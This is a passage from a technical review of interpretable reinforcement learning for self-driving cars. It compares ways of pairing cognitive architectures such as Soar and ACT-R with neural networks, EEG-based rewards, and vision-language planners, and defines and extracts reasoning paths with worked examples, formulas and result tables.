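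Deng and colleagues name the measures in their account of the experiment but don't give formulas for them. They attribute the hand-written model's high reasoning success to its "reasoning completeness", which suggests that reasoning success measures how often the rules produce a decision when the model needs one, whether or not the decision is good. The completion rate appears to be the average share of the route that the car covered. Success must be a stricter measure, because at the intersection the humans completed 99.56% of the route on average and still failed in about one trial in six. Perhaps they failed at the very end of the route. More likely, given their instructions, a run could reach the destination and still count as a failure because of a collision or a broken traffic rule.

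On this reading, the hand-written model almost always had a rule to follow on the highway, but following it usually led to failure. If a successful run counts as 100% completion and the success and completion rates cover the same runs, the model's failed runs must have covered about 85% of the route on average, compared with about 65% for the humans and 56% for the literal model. This suggests that the hand-written model tended to fail late, though Deng and colleagues do not describe what went wrong in individual runs, and other explanations are possible if failed runs could reach the end.

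Training on utilities could not have repaired a gap in the rules, because utilities can only rank what the rules already contain. If every rule that matches a cut-in from the right tells the car to keep its speed, learning can change how these rules rank, but the car will keep its speed however much data is used, because no rule offers braking. The literal model, built from drivers' own words, might include that option simply because one of 34 people mentioned it, though this is speculation.

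The literal model shows the reverse pattern on the highway, with the lowest reasoning success of the three (87.62%) and the highest driving success. On the reading above, its rules produced no decision in roughly one case in eight, yet it drove successfully more than twice as often as the hand-written model. Reasoning success was therefore a poor guide to driving on the highway, which also matters when readable rules are used in safety validation.

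The human drivers succeeded in only 53.73% of highway trials, and their choices were the standard for every reward. A model that earned full reward at every step would have learned to drive like people who failed nearly half the time. The literal model's 58.70% success rate isn't distinguishable from the human rate and is about what one should expect from a successful imitator. It provides little evidence about whether the method could produce a driver better than the people it learned from.

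The human rate may be unrepresentative because the scene is a deliberate corner case and driving in a headset removes cues such as the feeling of acceleration. But if the trials exaggerate how badly people drive, they also exaggerate how badly the models learned to drive. A developer who wanted a safer car could keep the rules and change the reward, for instance by rewarding agreement only when the human's trial succeeded, or by adding a large penalty for collisions. The first option would leave fewer highway trials to learn from, about 36 by the counts above. Under the second, a utility would no longer simply measure what people do.

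### Measuring agreement with human choices

Success rates don't show whether a model makes the same choices as people, which is the stated goal of the training. For this, Deng and colleagues compare two distributions, P for the model's decisions and Q for the human ones, by their *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$JS(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

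KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P × log(P/M) over the possible decisions and grows as the two distributions become more different. JS is 0 if the model and the humans make each choice equally often, and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, if they never make the same choice. In the earlier example, where 60% of people yield and the model yields 80% of the time, JS is only about 0.024, even though a pedestrian would notice the difference.

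Deng and colleagues took the ten situations with the most human decisions. At intervals throughout training, they ran each model as many times as there were human decisions in each situation and compared the results. The literal model had the lowest divergence on average. The hand-written model's divergence hardly changed during training in the intersection and lane-change scenes, which they take as a sign that it depends more on its designers' judgement than on learning from drivers. Yet it drove well in both scenes, so agreement with people and driving success did not go together there. The same was true to some extent on the highway.

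Using only the ten most common situations makes the statistics more reliable, since a distribution based on three decisions would be mostly noise, but it leaves out rare situations, where a driving model is most likely to do something strange. The same 34 drivers also supplied the interviews, the rewards and the distributions for the comparison, so a low divergence shows only that the model learned these drivers' habits. Showing that it learned anything about drivers in general would require a new group of drivers.

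The supplemented model learned somewhat but stayed further from the human distributions. Deng and colleagues suggest that the language model added too many conditions to the rules. With stricter conditions, fewer rules match each situation, so the model has fewer options for reproducing the variety in human behavior. This explanation fits the divergence results better than the reasoning success rates. Stricter conditions should also leave more situations with no matching rule, but the supplemented model reached a decision at least as often as the literal one in every scene. It may have had more rules, or the added guesses may have been wrong in ways unrelated to strictness.

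The divergence compares how often the model and the humans made each choice, but it does not measure timing. At the intersection, the humans took 16.08 seconds on average and the literal model took 7.25 seconds. Early crashes cannot explain the difference, because both covered more than 99% of the route. The model may have accelerated harder on an empty stretch, or it may have given way as often as the humans did but set off much sooner, while the pedestrian was still close to the car.

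## Cognitive models as teachers, reward sources, observers and templates

In NL2CA, production rules determine the action, so the record of which rules fired shows why the car braked. Most other methods tie the driving software less closely to a model of human thought. Some researchers use a cognitive model to correct a network during training or to supply its reward. Others use one to interpret a network from outside, or copy only the general structure of human thinking. Rahmani and colleagues use a single class for methods that build theories of human attention, risk perception and decision-making into learned systems. For explaining why a car braked, it is more useful to distinguish methods by how much of the cognitive model is still in use when the car decides.

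### Soar as a driving instructor

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid lane change strategy of autonomous vehicles*, use Soar to teach a neural network when to change lanes. Their five-step method, SOAR-ACPPO, is a variant of PPO with adaptive clipping (AC).

1. RuleCOSI+, an algorithm that condenses a collection of decision trees into a short list of IF-THEN rules, extracts lane-change rules from driving data.
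2. The developers give Soar these rules as its knowledge of the task.
3. The network practises in simulation, and Soar can intervene by substituting its own action for the network's.
4. PPO updates the network, with different limits on the update depending on whether Soar or the network chose the action.
5. Soar intervenes less as training goes on, until the network drives alone.

NL2CA starts from what drivers said about their decisions, whereas RuleCOSI+ finds regularities in recorded driving. A mined rule might read: IF the car ahead is more than 10 km/h slower and the gap on the left exceeds 30 m, THEN change left. This is easy to read, but perhaps no driver thought in those terms. Rule mining can pick up coincidences, as a network can, but a person who reads a mined rule can spot the coincidence and delete the rule.

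Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, a follow-up by the same group, set out how the adaptive clipping works. Ordinary PPO stops paying for a change once the ratio ρ of new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Here the range depends on who chose the action:

$$
\rho_t \in
\begin{cases}
[\,1-(\epsilon-\epsilon'),\; 1+(\epsilon+\epsilon')\,] & \text{if the teacher chose it}\\
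[\,1-(\epsilon+\epsilon'),\; 1+(\epsilon-\epsilon')\,] & \text{if the network chose it}
\end{cases}
$$

$$\epsilon' = \psi\,\frac{\pi(a^{s}\mid s)-\pi(a^{t}\mid s)+1}{2}, \qquad 0 \le \psi \le \epsilon$$

The network's preferred action is aˢ, the teacher's is aᵗ, and π gives the network's probability for each. The shift ε′ is largest when the network assigns a high probability to aˢ and a low probability to aᵗ.

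Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry. The network gives a probability of 0.7 to changing left and 0.2 to staying in the lane, but Soar selects staying because of a rule about the car in the left lane. With ε and ψ both at 0.2, as in the follow-up, ε′ is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.15. The range for Soar's action is 0.95 to 1.35, so the update encourages raising the probability of staying from 0.20 to as much as 0.27 if staying turned out well, or lowering it to no less than 0.19 if it turned out badly. For a lane change selected by the network, the range is 0.65 to 1.05, so the update encourages a rise from 0.70 to at most 0.735 or a fall to no less than 0.455.

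The network therefore learns the teacher's actions quickly and unlearns them slowly, and does the opposite with its own. This makes sense early in training, when the teacher is usually right. But if one of the mined rules is wrong, the same clipping makes the network slower to unlearn it.

The follow-up also describes a schedule for withdrawing the teacher. The teacher takes over when it estimates that its action is worth more than the student's by some margin, and the margin grows as training goes on:

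$$Q^{t}-Q^{s} > (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,n/3-10}}$$

Here n counts the training episodes and ε is 0.5, a tolerance separate from PPO's clipping constant. At the start τ is almost 1, so any advantage triggers the teacher. τ falls to 0.5 by episode 30 and is practically 0 by episode 60. Training lasts 300,000 steps at 5,000 per episode, or 60 episodes if none ends early. As τ falls, it also shrinks the shift in the clipping ranges and the penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities, so training ends as ordinary PPO. Zhou and colleagues say that the probability of intervention falls to 0. By the formula alone, however, the margin stops growing at 0.5, so the teacher would still take over if the advantage were larger than that.

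After Soar is withdrawn, its rules remain on file, and a log of its interventions can be kept too. A developer could use these to look up why Soar rejected a lane change halfway through training. They don't explain the actions of the finished network, which is as opaque as any other. Zhou and colleagues claim only "a certain degree of interpretability" for the Soar teacher, which seems right.

The teacher is withdrawn so that the student network can outperform it. Zhou and colleagues report that the student did so in the follow-up's simulated highway lane changes, even when the teacher was suboptimal. Where the student does better, it must be choosing differently, so the teacher's rules are the wrong explanation in the cases that justify the withdrawal. The rules might still have served as a rough guide to the network if it had only learned to copy them.

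Zhou and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the teacher and student together earn at least as much reward on average as the teacher alone. The guarantee doesn't cover the student driving without the teacher.

The follow-up replaces Soar with a neural network as the teacher. The network was trained with PPO in Highway-env, a lightweight simulator, before it supervised the student in the more realistic CARLA. This suggests that the teacher does not need to be readable. Soar may be easier to set up or correct than a network, but that would help only the developer during training.

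In the follow-up, the student receives the teacher's proposed action as part of its input, and the withdrawal schedule doesn't remove it. This would matter more if Soar were still the teacher, because a passenger could at least see that Soar proposed staying in the lane, why it did, and whether the network chose the same action. The network could still choose a different action, and if it chose the same one, it might have done so for another reason.

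### A reward from the brain

In Qi and colleagues' 2023 framework, the cognitive model provides the reward, so its readable rules affect only training. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) derives part of the reward from drivers' brain activity and uses no cognitive model.

They measured this activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. When something unexpected happens, the signal tends to show a positive peak, called the P3, 300 to 500 milliseconds later. Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people to drive in CARLA with a virtual-reality headset and steering wheel. They excluded 12 for motion sickness or weak engagement with the task, which left 20.

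In the emergency-braking scenario, participants followed a car that travelled at up to 8 m/s and braked without warning, 4 to 7 seconds after the previous event. The researchers told them that another car was close behind, so hanging back was unattractive. In comparison sessions, software handled the pedals and participants only steered. The peak was much larger when participants had to brake themselves. A later peak was associated with a slower reaction, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.0438).

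A self-driving car can't rely on a driver wearing an electrode cap, so Zhuang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the brain response from images of the scene. The network classifies each response as high or low, with the threshold set at 1.7 microvolts to split the training cases in half. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard image classifier was right 81% of the time but processed 73 images a second, compared with the network's 204. This difference in speed matters when training calls the predictor a million times.

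The reward at each step combines the prediction with more conventional terms. With the paper's constants filled in, it is

$$r_t = -\hat{y}(s_t) - 100\,[\text{collision}] - \omega\,[\text{idle}] + \delta\, r_{\mathrm{gap}}(s_t)$$

The prediction ŷ is the probability of a high brain response, the bracketed terms are 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and r_gap rewards a good following distance. Since ŷ cannot exceed 1, a hundred steps at its maximum carry the same penalty as one crash. But crashes are rare, and the penalty comes too late to identify which earlier step was the mistake. The prediction is available at every step, so it could plausibly help a learner even if it were fairly crude.

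Zhuang and colleagues score driving from 0 to 100 by multiplying a collision penalty by the share of the route that the car completed. In emergency braking, the agent with the brain-derived term scored 79, and the standard version of the same learning algorithm scored 16. An agent that learned from human preferences scored 66, after three people spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of video clips. In a left-turn scenario, the three agents scored 57, 45 and 49 respectively.

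Each score summarizes only five training runs. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations over those runs, the gap between 79 and 16 is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 79 and 66 is well under one standard error, and the left-turn differences are not much clearer. However, the spreads may not be standard deviations, because the paper reports one route completion as 85 ± 43, and percentages between 0 and 100 with a mean of 85 can't have a standard deviation of 43.

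The result in emergency braking may well be real, but it adds nothing to interpretability. The P3 is a single voltage peak whose size indicates roughly how much effort or surprise an event caused, but not what the event was or what the driver concluded from it. A driver whose P3 peaks when a pedestrian steps off the kerb could be thinking about right of way or about something unrelated. Two opaque networks then separate the driver's brain from the car's action, one that predicts the peak and one that drives.

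The reward is also an odd measure of what people value, because it penalizes scenes that demand effort whether or not the driver handled them well. This is sensible for car following, where a larger gap means fewer alarming moments. At an intersection, it could lead an agent to avoid pedestrians by waiting far longer than any person would, although the penalty for standing still partly offsets this. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is specific to its scenario and that they tested only two scenarios.

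They also plotted which parts of the image the driving network weighted most. The weights concentrated on the lead car with the brain-derived reward and were more scattered in the other models. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the network represented the lead car's behavior or why it then braked.

### ACT-R as an observer

A cognitive model can also interpret the learner from outside. The published examples come from games, but they address a problem that driving shares. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues examined a network that played a small mission in the strategy game StarCraft II. A unit has to reach one of two beacons, a green one worth few points or an orange one worth more. The network learned to click on the most valuable beacon on the screen. This works unless the green beacon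 lies on the straight line to the orange one. In that case the unit runs into the green beacon, and the round ends with only the small reward.

A competent human player would go around a blocked path. The network may fail to do so because it has never learned to make a detour, or because it does not distinguish a blocked path from a clear one. Its clicks are the same in both cases, but an engineer would want to know the cause, because more practice at detours won't fix the second problem.

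Somers and colleagues built an ACT-R model that makes predictions from stored examples. Each example is a chunk that records which beacons were present, whether the path was blocked, what an expert would have done, and 256 numbers that describe the activity of one layer of the network. For a new scene, ACT-R retrieves the chunk whose 256 numbers are closest to the network's current activity and predicts the action in that chunk. The match uses only these numbers, so if the network's activity is much the same for two kinds of scene, ACT-R will confuse their chunks.

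The model predicted 70.09% of the network's actions overall and 99.95% when only the green beacon was present. With both beacons present, its accuracy fell to 49.04% for clear paths and 36.04% for blocked ones. In about half of the clear-path scenes, it retrieved a memory of going around. These errors are the main result because they show that ACT-R could not detect a difference in the layer that matched an expert's distinction between "blocked" and "clear". When Somers and colleagues plotted the layer's activity separately, they found three clusters where an expert would have four categories, with blocked and clear paths overlapping. They conclude that the network lacks the concept of blocking.

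The conclusion holds for that layer but is less secure for the whole network. The layer helps choose the type of action, such as a click, while another part of the network chooses where on the screen to click. Somers and colleagues picked the layer partly because it is insensitive to position, but whether one thing blocks another depends on position. The network's behaviour supports their reading, since it never avoided the green beacon. But an observer connected to the wrong layer of a driving network could report a concept as missing when it is represented elsewhere in the network.

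An ACT-R observer could be very useful for the right turn in the first section, where two networks slow down at the same moments, one for a moving pedestrian and the other for the walk signal. The observer could store examples labeled for both the pedestrian and the signal. If it kept retrieving examples of an empty crosswalk for scenes in which a pedestrian crosses against the signal, an engineer would have good reason to suspect that the network responds to the signal.

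Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked from behaviour alone. Their network moves through a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal defended by a predator. One good strategy is to lure the predator into a chase by standing still two squares away, then slip past it. They recorded 500 games by the network and 500 by a human expert, a co-author of the paper, and loaded them into two ACT-R models as memories.

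Each memory j holds features of a situation (the angle and distance to the goal, to the predator and so on) and the decision dⱼ that followed. In a new situation i, the model computes a match M(i, j) with each memory, turns the matches into recall probabilities Pⱼ with a softmax (σ is 1 here), and averages the remembered decisions:

$$u = \sum_j P_j\, d_j$$

The model then chooses the decision with the largest value. To explain that decision, Mitsopoulos and colleagues calculate how much u would change if one feature changed slightly, and they call this measure cognitive salience.

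A driving version of the model might have two memories, both with a green light. In one, a pedestrian was 2 m from the car's path and the car slowed down. In the other, a pedestrian was 10 m away and the car carried on. If the match falls by 0.5 for every metre of difference, a pedestrian at 4 m gives matches of −1 and −3, and the model slows down with probability 0.88. At 5 m, the matches are −1.5 and −2.5, and the probability drops to 0.73. Distance therefore has high salience, and the explanation would be that the car slowed because the pedestrian was close.

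In the grid, the method gave sensible answers. The angle to the goal most influenced the direction of movement, and the distance to the predator most influenced the decision to stand still. The model of the network predicted about 85% of the network's moves, and the model of the human predicted about 75% of the human's. Some of the misses are harmless, since left then down ends in the same square as down then left. Playing alone, both ACT-R models reached the goal in 94% of games, against 100% for the network and 98% for the human. The network would probably have won the 6% of games that its model lost, so the model's account of the network's strategy must have been wrong in those games.

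Cognitive salience can also misrepresent which features the network uses. In the driving example, both memories have a green light, so a change of colour would lower both matches equally and leave the probability at 0.88. The signal therefore gets a salience of zero, even if the network depends on it entirely. And if every memory with a nearby pedestrian also had a walk signal, both features would get credit no matter which one the network used. The calculation measures what separates the memories, so how well it reflects the network depends on how varied the recorded situations are. Somers and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it examines activity inside the network.

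In a later article, *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) argue that modelling the human and the machine in the same architecture lets researchers find where the two differ. The grid gave a small example, in which the human preferred to approach the predator head-on and the network preferred to approach it diagonally. For a driver supervising a partly automated car, a warning that the car is about to do something she wouldn't could be more useful than a full explanation.

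All of these observers give post-hoc explanations, since the network drives the car whether or not ACT-R is running. Someone also has to choose the labels beforehand. If no one includes a feature for the walk signal, none of their explanations will show that it matters.

### Templates for language-model planners

Several recent planners use a *vision-language model*, a language model that accepts images, and arrange its work in stages that resemble human thinking. This is the most popular way of borrowing from psychology but also the loosest, because everything inside the stages comes from machine learning.

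Lu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ReAL-AD*, divide driving into strategy, decision and operation. At the top, the vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes a few sentences about what matters in the scene. It then fills in a form with four commands, for direction, emergency action, lane and speed. A trajectory decoder produces the car's path in two passes, a rough one and a refined one:

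$$z^{c} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu^{c},\sigma^{c} \,\big|\, f,\, g_{\mathrm{reactive}}\big), \qquad z^{f} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu^{f},\sigma^{f} \,\big|\, f,\, z^{c},\, g_{\mathrm{regulatory}}\big)$$

f stands for the features of the car and its surroundings. The direction and emergency commands (g_reactive) shape the rough motion zᶜ, and the lane and speed commands (g_regulatory) shape the refinement zᶠ. Lu and colleagues justify this order by saying that human drivers react first and adjust deliberately afterwards.

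ReAL-AD belongs in the same family, but it learns from recorded trajectories rather than through reinforcement learning. In tests on nuScenes and Bench2Drive, Lu and colleagues report a 33% lower average distance from the recorded path and 32% fewer collisions than the planner they built on. Other cars can react to the planner in Bench2Drive, which runs in simulation, but not in nuScenes, which consists of recorded drives.

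The written strategy is easy to read, but it affects the trajectory indirectly. A text encoder and a small trainable network turn it into a vector. Training moves that vector towards an encoding of the path the human driver took by minimizing the cosine distance between the two. If the strategy is to drive cautiously but the human drove normally, training moves the vector for "caution" towards normal driving. The planner therefore receives a vector whose meaning depends on the human trajectories, while a passenger reads the original text.

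In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the model detects a football on the road and outputs a warning that children may follow it. Its commands are then to continue straight, take no emergency action, keep the lane and maintain speed. This may be good driving if the car was already going slowly. But the warning, the most human part of the reasoning, has no visible effect on any of the commands, and a reader can't tell whether it affected the path.

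The boundaries between the three tiers are also rather loose. Lu and colleagues first place lane and speed choices at the decision level, but later put lane and speed commands under operation. In a cognitive model, such a change would alter predictions about response times or errors, and an experiment could show it to be wrong. ReAL-AD makes no predictions about people, so its template can be tested for usefulness in planning but not for accuracy as psychology.

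Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) use a different hierarchy in *CogAD*. Their planner perceives the whole scene before its details, then chooses an intention and generates several possible trajectories for it. They report strong results on the same two benchmarks, particularly in rare situations. Here too, "cognitive" describes how the networks are arranged.

*LeapVAD* (2025) uses dual-process theory as its template. Its analytic process, the counterpart of System 2, reasons about driving scenes in language, reflects on accidents and stores the lessons in a memory bank. Its heuristic process, the counterpart of System 1, learns from that experience and retrieves similar cases as it drives. The system has run in the CARLA and DriveArena simulators. This division resembles chunking in Soar, except that the rules Soar learns state their conditions explicitly, while training spreads LeapVAD's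 lessons across a network's weights. The memory bank is more promising for interpretability, because a person can at least inspect the retrieved cases.

One practical reason to split fast and slow thinking is that language models write one *token*, roughly a short word, at a time. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second and an explanation takes 60. The car from the right-turn example, at 20 km/h, would travel almost 7 m before the explanation was complete, which is further than it travels in the time Salvucci's model allows for moving a foot to the brake. ReAL-AD's four-command form is quick to fill in, but its strategy text takes longer, and if developers want the reasons to come before the action, every word delays the action. They can shorten the reasoning, run it less often than the controls, or do it during training instead, but each of these gives the passenger less explanation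 of the current moment.

Researchers apply reinforcement learning to these models by rewarding the driving that follows from their written reasoning. *Drive-R1* (2025) first trains a vision-language model on examples with long and short chains of reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards for the predicted trajectory and for the *meta-action*, a coarse label such as "slow down". The tests use nuScenes and a set of driving questions based on it. The paper starts from the observation that models of this kind often get good results by extrapolating the car's past motion, with little use of the images, and that their reasoning often fails to match their plan.

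In *MindDrive* (2025), one part of the system picks a driving decision from a limited set of verbal options, and another turns the decision into a trajectory. The car tries out the trajectory in simulation, and the reward goes back to the verbal decision. This makes trial and error manageable because there are far fewer decisions than trajectories. Of these planners, *MindDrive* is structurally the closest to a set of production rules competing by utility. However, a production rule pairs a condition with an action, and a decision such as "slow down" gives only the action.

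*ReCogDrive* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a planner that is separate from its vision-language model. The vision-language model first learns to answer questions about driving. The planner then generates a trajectory from that model's internal representations, without going through text. The reward is a driving score from the NAVSIM benchmark. The language model may therefore answer fluently about a pedestrian while the planner makes little use of that information.

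None of these rewards measures whether the stated reasons are true. In the right-turn example, a model might write "the pedestrian has the right of way, so slow down" or "the light is about to change, so slow down". If the resulting trajectories are equally good, both texts earn the same reward and training reinforces both. A reward for good driving favours true reasons only to the extent that false ones lead to worse driving. Experiments can test this by altering the text and observing how the trajectory changes, if at all.

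### The pairings compared

The table sorts the pairings by what chooses the action and what a person can read when it happens. NL2CA is included for comparison.

| Role of the cognitive model | Example | Contribution | What chooses the action | Readable at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | NL2CA | Supplies the rules, with learned utilities | Production rules | The rules that fired |
| Teacher | SOAR-ACPPO | Overrules the network during training | Neural network | Nothing, after Soar's withdrawal |
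| Reward source | Qi and colleagues' 2023 framework | Simulates the human decision that sets the reward | The trained learner | Nothing, if the learner is a neural network |
| None (brain data as reward) | Zhuang and colleagues | Predicted brain response lowers the reward | Neural network | Nothing |
| Observer of network activity | Somers and colleagues | Tests whether a layer separates human concepts | Neural network | Post-hoc explanation |
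| Observer of behaviour | Mitsopoulos and colleagues | Imitates the network and ranks features by influence | Neural network | Post-hoc explanation |
| Template, three tiers | Lu and colleagues | Orders the planner's stages | Trajectory decoder | Strategy text and four commands |
| Template, two processes | LeapVAD | Separates slow reasoning from fast driving | Heuristic process | Retrieved cases |
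| Template, with rewarded reasoning | Drive-R1 | Step-by-step reasoning before the plan | Vision-language model | Written reasoning and a meta-action |
| Template, with rewarded decisions | MindDrive | Decision in words before the trajectory | Language model in two parts | The decision in words |

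## Reasoning paths and how they are extracted

Different pairings of learners and cognitive models produce different readable outputs, such as a list of fired rules, a retrieved case or a paragraph describing a strategy, but only some of these are reasoning paths.

### What counts as a reasoning path

In symbols, the reasoning path from a perceived scene to an action is a sequence

$$s_0 \to (r_1, c_1) \to \dots \to (r_n, c_n) \to a, \qquad c_i = r_i(s_0, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

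The start, s₀, is the full input to the decision process. It consists of the scene as the car perceived it, which may differ from the real street, and any goal or memory carried over from earlier. Each step consists of a rule rᵢ and the conclusion cᵢ reached by applying that rule to s₀ and the earlier conclusions. The end, a, is a command to the controls, such as a brake setting. "Be careful" can't be the end because too many actions fit it.

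A reasoning path is complete if someone with the record and the rules can replay it and arrive at the same action without filling in missing steps. "There was a person on the crosswalk, so the car braked" is incomplete if the same policy sometimes keeps going with a person on the crosswalk, because the record must be leaving out something else that affected the decision.

Completeness alone is too broad a criterion, because anyone with a neural network's weights can replay its arithmetic and get the same action every time. The conclusions must also be meaningful to a reader, such as "possible conflict with a pedestrian" rather than the activity of a network layer. Completeness also doesn't establish faithfulness, since an invented path can replay perfectly.

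### Explanations that are not paths

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, which in the right-turn scene might include the pedestrian. A feature attribution scores the influence of each named input, perhaps 0.6 for the pedestrian's distance and 0.1 for the signal. Both show which inputs influenced the action but not the rule that connects them to it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, also object that such explanations are unstable, because different tools or observers can arrive at different interpretations.

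Saulières defines a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies which part of the input would have to change for the output to change. For example, the car would have kept going if the pedestrian had been 3 m farther away. This shows where the policy's behaviour changes, but not how the policy determines that point. A reasoning path often provides counterfactuals as well. If a rule in the path tests whether the distance is below 8 m, a reader can see that the test would have failed at 8 m or more.

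A readable picture of the scene can be mistaken for a reasoning path. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in CARLA on camera and lidar images. A network compresses recent sensor data into a set of numbers, and the policy uses them to choose an action. A separate decoder turns the same numbers into a bird's-eye picture of the road and surrounding vehicles, called a semantic mask. Over 10,000 frames, the mask differed from the true picture by an average of 0.032 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mask is accurate overall, but it could omit a car covering 30 of its 4,096 pixels with hardly any effect on the average error.

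Chen and colleagues write that their framework "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". In terms of the definition, the mask describes only s₀, and it does so indirectly because the policy doesn't use the mask.

Past experience can also serve as an explanation. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a CARLA agent that keeps its Q values in a table, and logged every update. They then replayed the log without some of the "bad experiences", which are updates involving events such as a collision or leaving the road. The test route was a 232 m loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached the goal from none of them after a replay that left out the bad experiences from the final training period, or after one that kept those experiences but removed their penalties.

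The replay can also explain single decisions. In one situation, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, which had taken it off the road in the same situation in training episode 435. Without that one update, accelerating scores higher than braking. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, they could make the original agent choose the failing action by removing a small group of bad experiences (median size one) or their penalties.

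These results need some care because many choices on the full route were nearly ties. The median gap between the two best values was 0.009, so a small edit could change the choice. Removing ordinary experiences also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where Irfan and colleagues could try it. The 47 decisions were also on the failing agents' routes, where the original agent seldom went.

D'BEAST explains how a Q value came about, not how the agent got from the scene to the action. The agent encodes the scene as seven features, looks up the values of nine actions and chooses the action with the highest value. Anyone can replay these simple steps, but they contain no intermediate conclusions to read.

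### Logging the rules that fired

A production system, such as an ACT-R model, produces a reasoning path as it runs. The developer only has to save it. Suppose a car with ACT-R-style rules reaches the right turn at 20 km/h. The signal is green, the crosswalk is 9 m ahead, and a person is walking on it but is still far from the car's path. The log might look like this:

| Step | Rules that matched (utility) | Rule that fired | Result |
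|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *notice-person* (5) | IF the goal is to turn right, a person is on the crosswalk and no conflict is on record, THEN record a possible conflict | Possible conflict |
| 2 | *yield* (6), *proceed* (4) | *yield*: IF the goal is to turn right and there is a possible conflict, THEN make yielding the goal | Goal: yield |
| 3 | *brake-early* (7) | IF the goal is to yield and the crosswalk is more than 5 m away, THEN brake gently | Brake at 30% |

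At step 2, the softmax that NL2CA uses converts the utilities into a probability of 0.80 for *yield*. A complete log also has to record the random draw that determined the choice. For example, a draw of 0.37 selects *yield* because it is below 0.80.

Listing the losing rule is useful because passengers may well ask why the car didn't go first, and the log shows that *proceed* matched but lost. If they ask why the car didn't sound its horn, the only explanation available from the log is that no rule for doing so matched.

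D'BEAST's method could help explain the utilities, which appear in the log only as numbers. A developer who had logged NL2CA's training could replay it without one driver's trials and see whether *yield* would still have a higher utility than *proceed*.

### Following a branch of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one condition of the scene at each node and branches left or right depending on the result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the action. The reasoning path is the sequence of branches taken. For the right turn, the path might be that a person is on the crosswalk and the distance is below 8 m, so the car brakes.

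Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because most modern methods need a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the return. Moving a threshold from 8 m to 8.01 m changes nothing in almost every scene and flips the decision in a few, so it provides no useful gradient. A *differentiable* or soft tree avoids the problem by replacing each yes-or-no question with a probability:

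$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here x is the list of features, w their weights, b a threshold and α the steepness of the transition. A soft tree can learn like any other neural network but is about as hard to interpret, because every node weighs every feature and every leaf contributes to every action.

A soft tree can be made *crisp* after training by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and rounding the probability to yes or no. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, point out that this produces a different policy from the one that was trained. Suppose a node controls braking, with a weight of −0.8 on the pedestrian's distance in metres, 0.3 on the car's speed in metres per second, b = −6.4 and α = 1. With the pedestrian 9 m away and the car moving at 5 m/s, the soft node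 gives a probability of 0.67 for braking. The crisp version ignores speed and brakes only if the distance is below 8 m, so the car doesn't brake.

Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) become crisp at every step of training instead of at the end. The trick is to calculate each choice as

$$h = h_{\mathrm{hard}} + h_{\mathrm{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}(h_{\mathrm{soft}})$$

where sg means "treat this as a constant when computing gradients". The last two terms cancel, so the tree acts on the crisp choice h_hard. But the gradient flows through h_soft, which does respond to small changes. It is only an approximation, since it belongs to a slightly different tree, but the tree that collects the rewards in training is the same one that a person later reads.

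The leaves contain short formulas instead of fixed actions, for example *acceleration = 0.5 × distance − 5*. The developer decides how many features each formula may use.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared these trees with other policies on four simulated driving tasks. In one, the policy steers along a curving lane. In the other three, it controls one vehicle among simulated human drivers and tries to keep traffic flowing on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring, and a figure-8 where the cars cross paths. The scores are total rewards averaged over five training runs.

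| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 | 69,377–83,458 |
| Medium network | 467.9 | 121.8 | 1,239.5 | 1,077.7 | 407–3,266 |
| Soft tree | 464.7 | 120.9 | 1,248.0 | 1,033.2 | 226–1,036 |
| Soft tree made crisp after training | −43,526.0 | 68.1 | 664.5 | 322.9 | 61–77 |
| ICCT, two features per leaf | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 | 125–205 |

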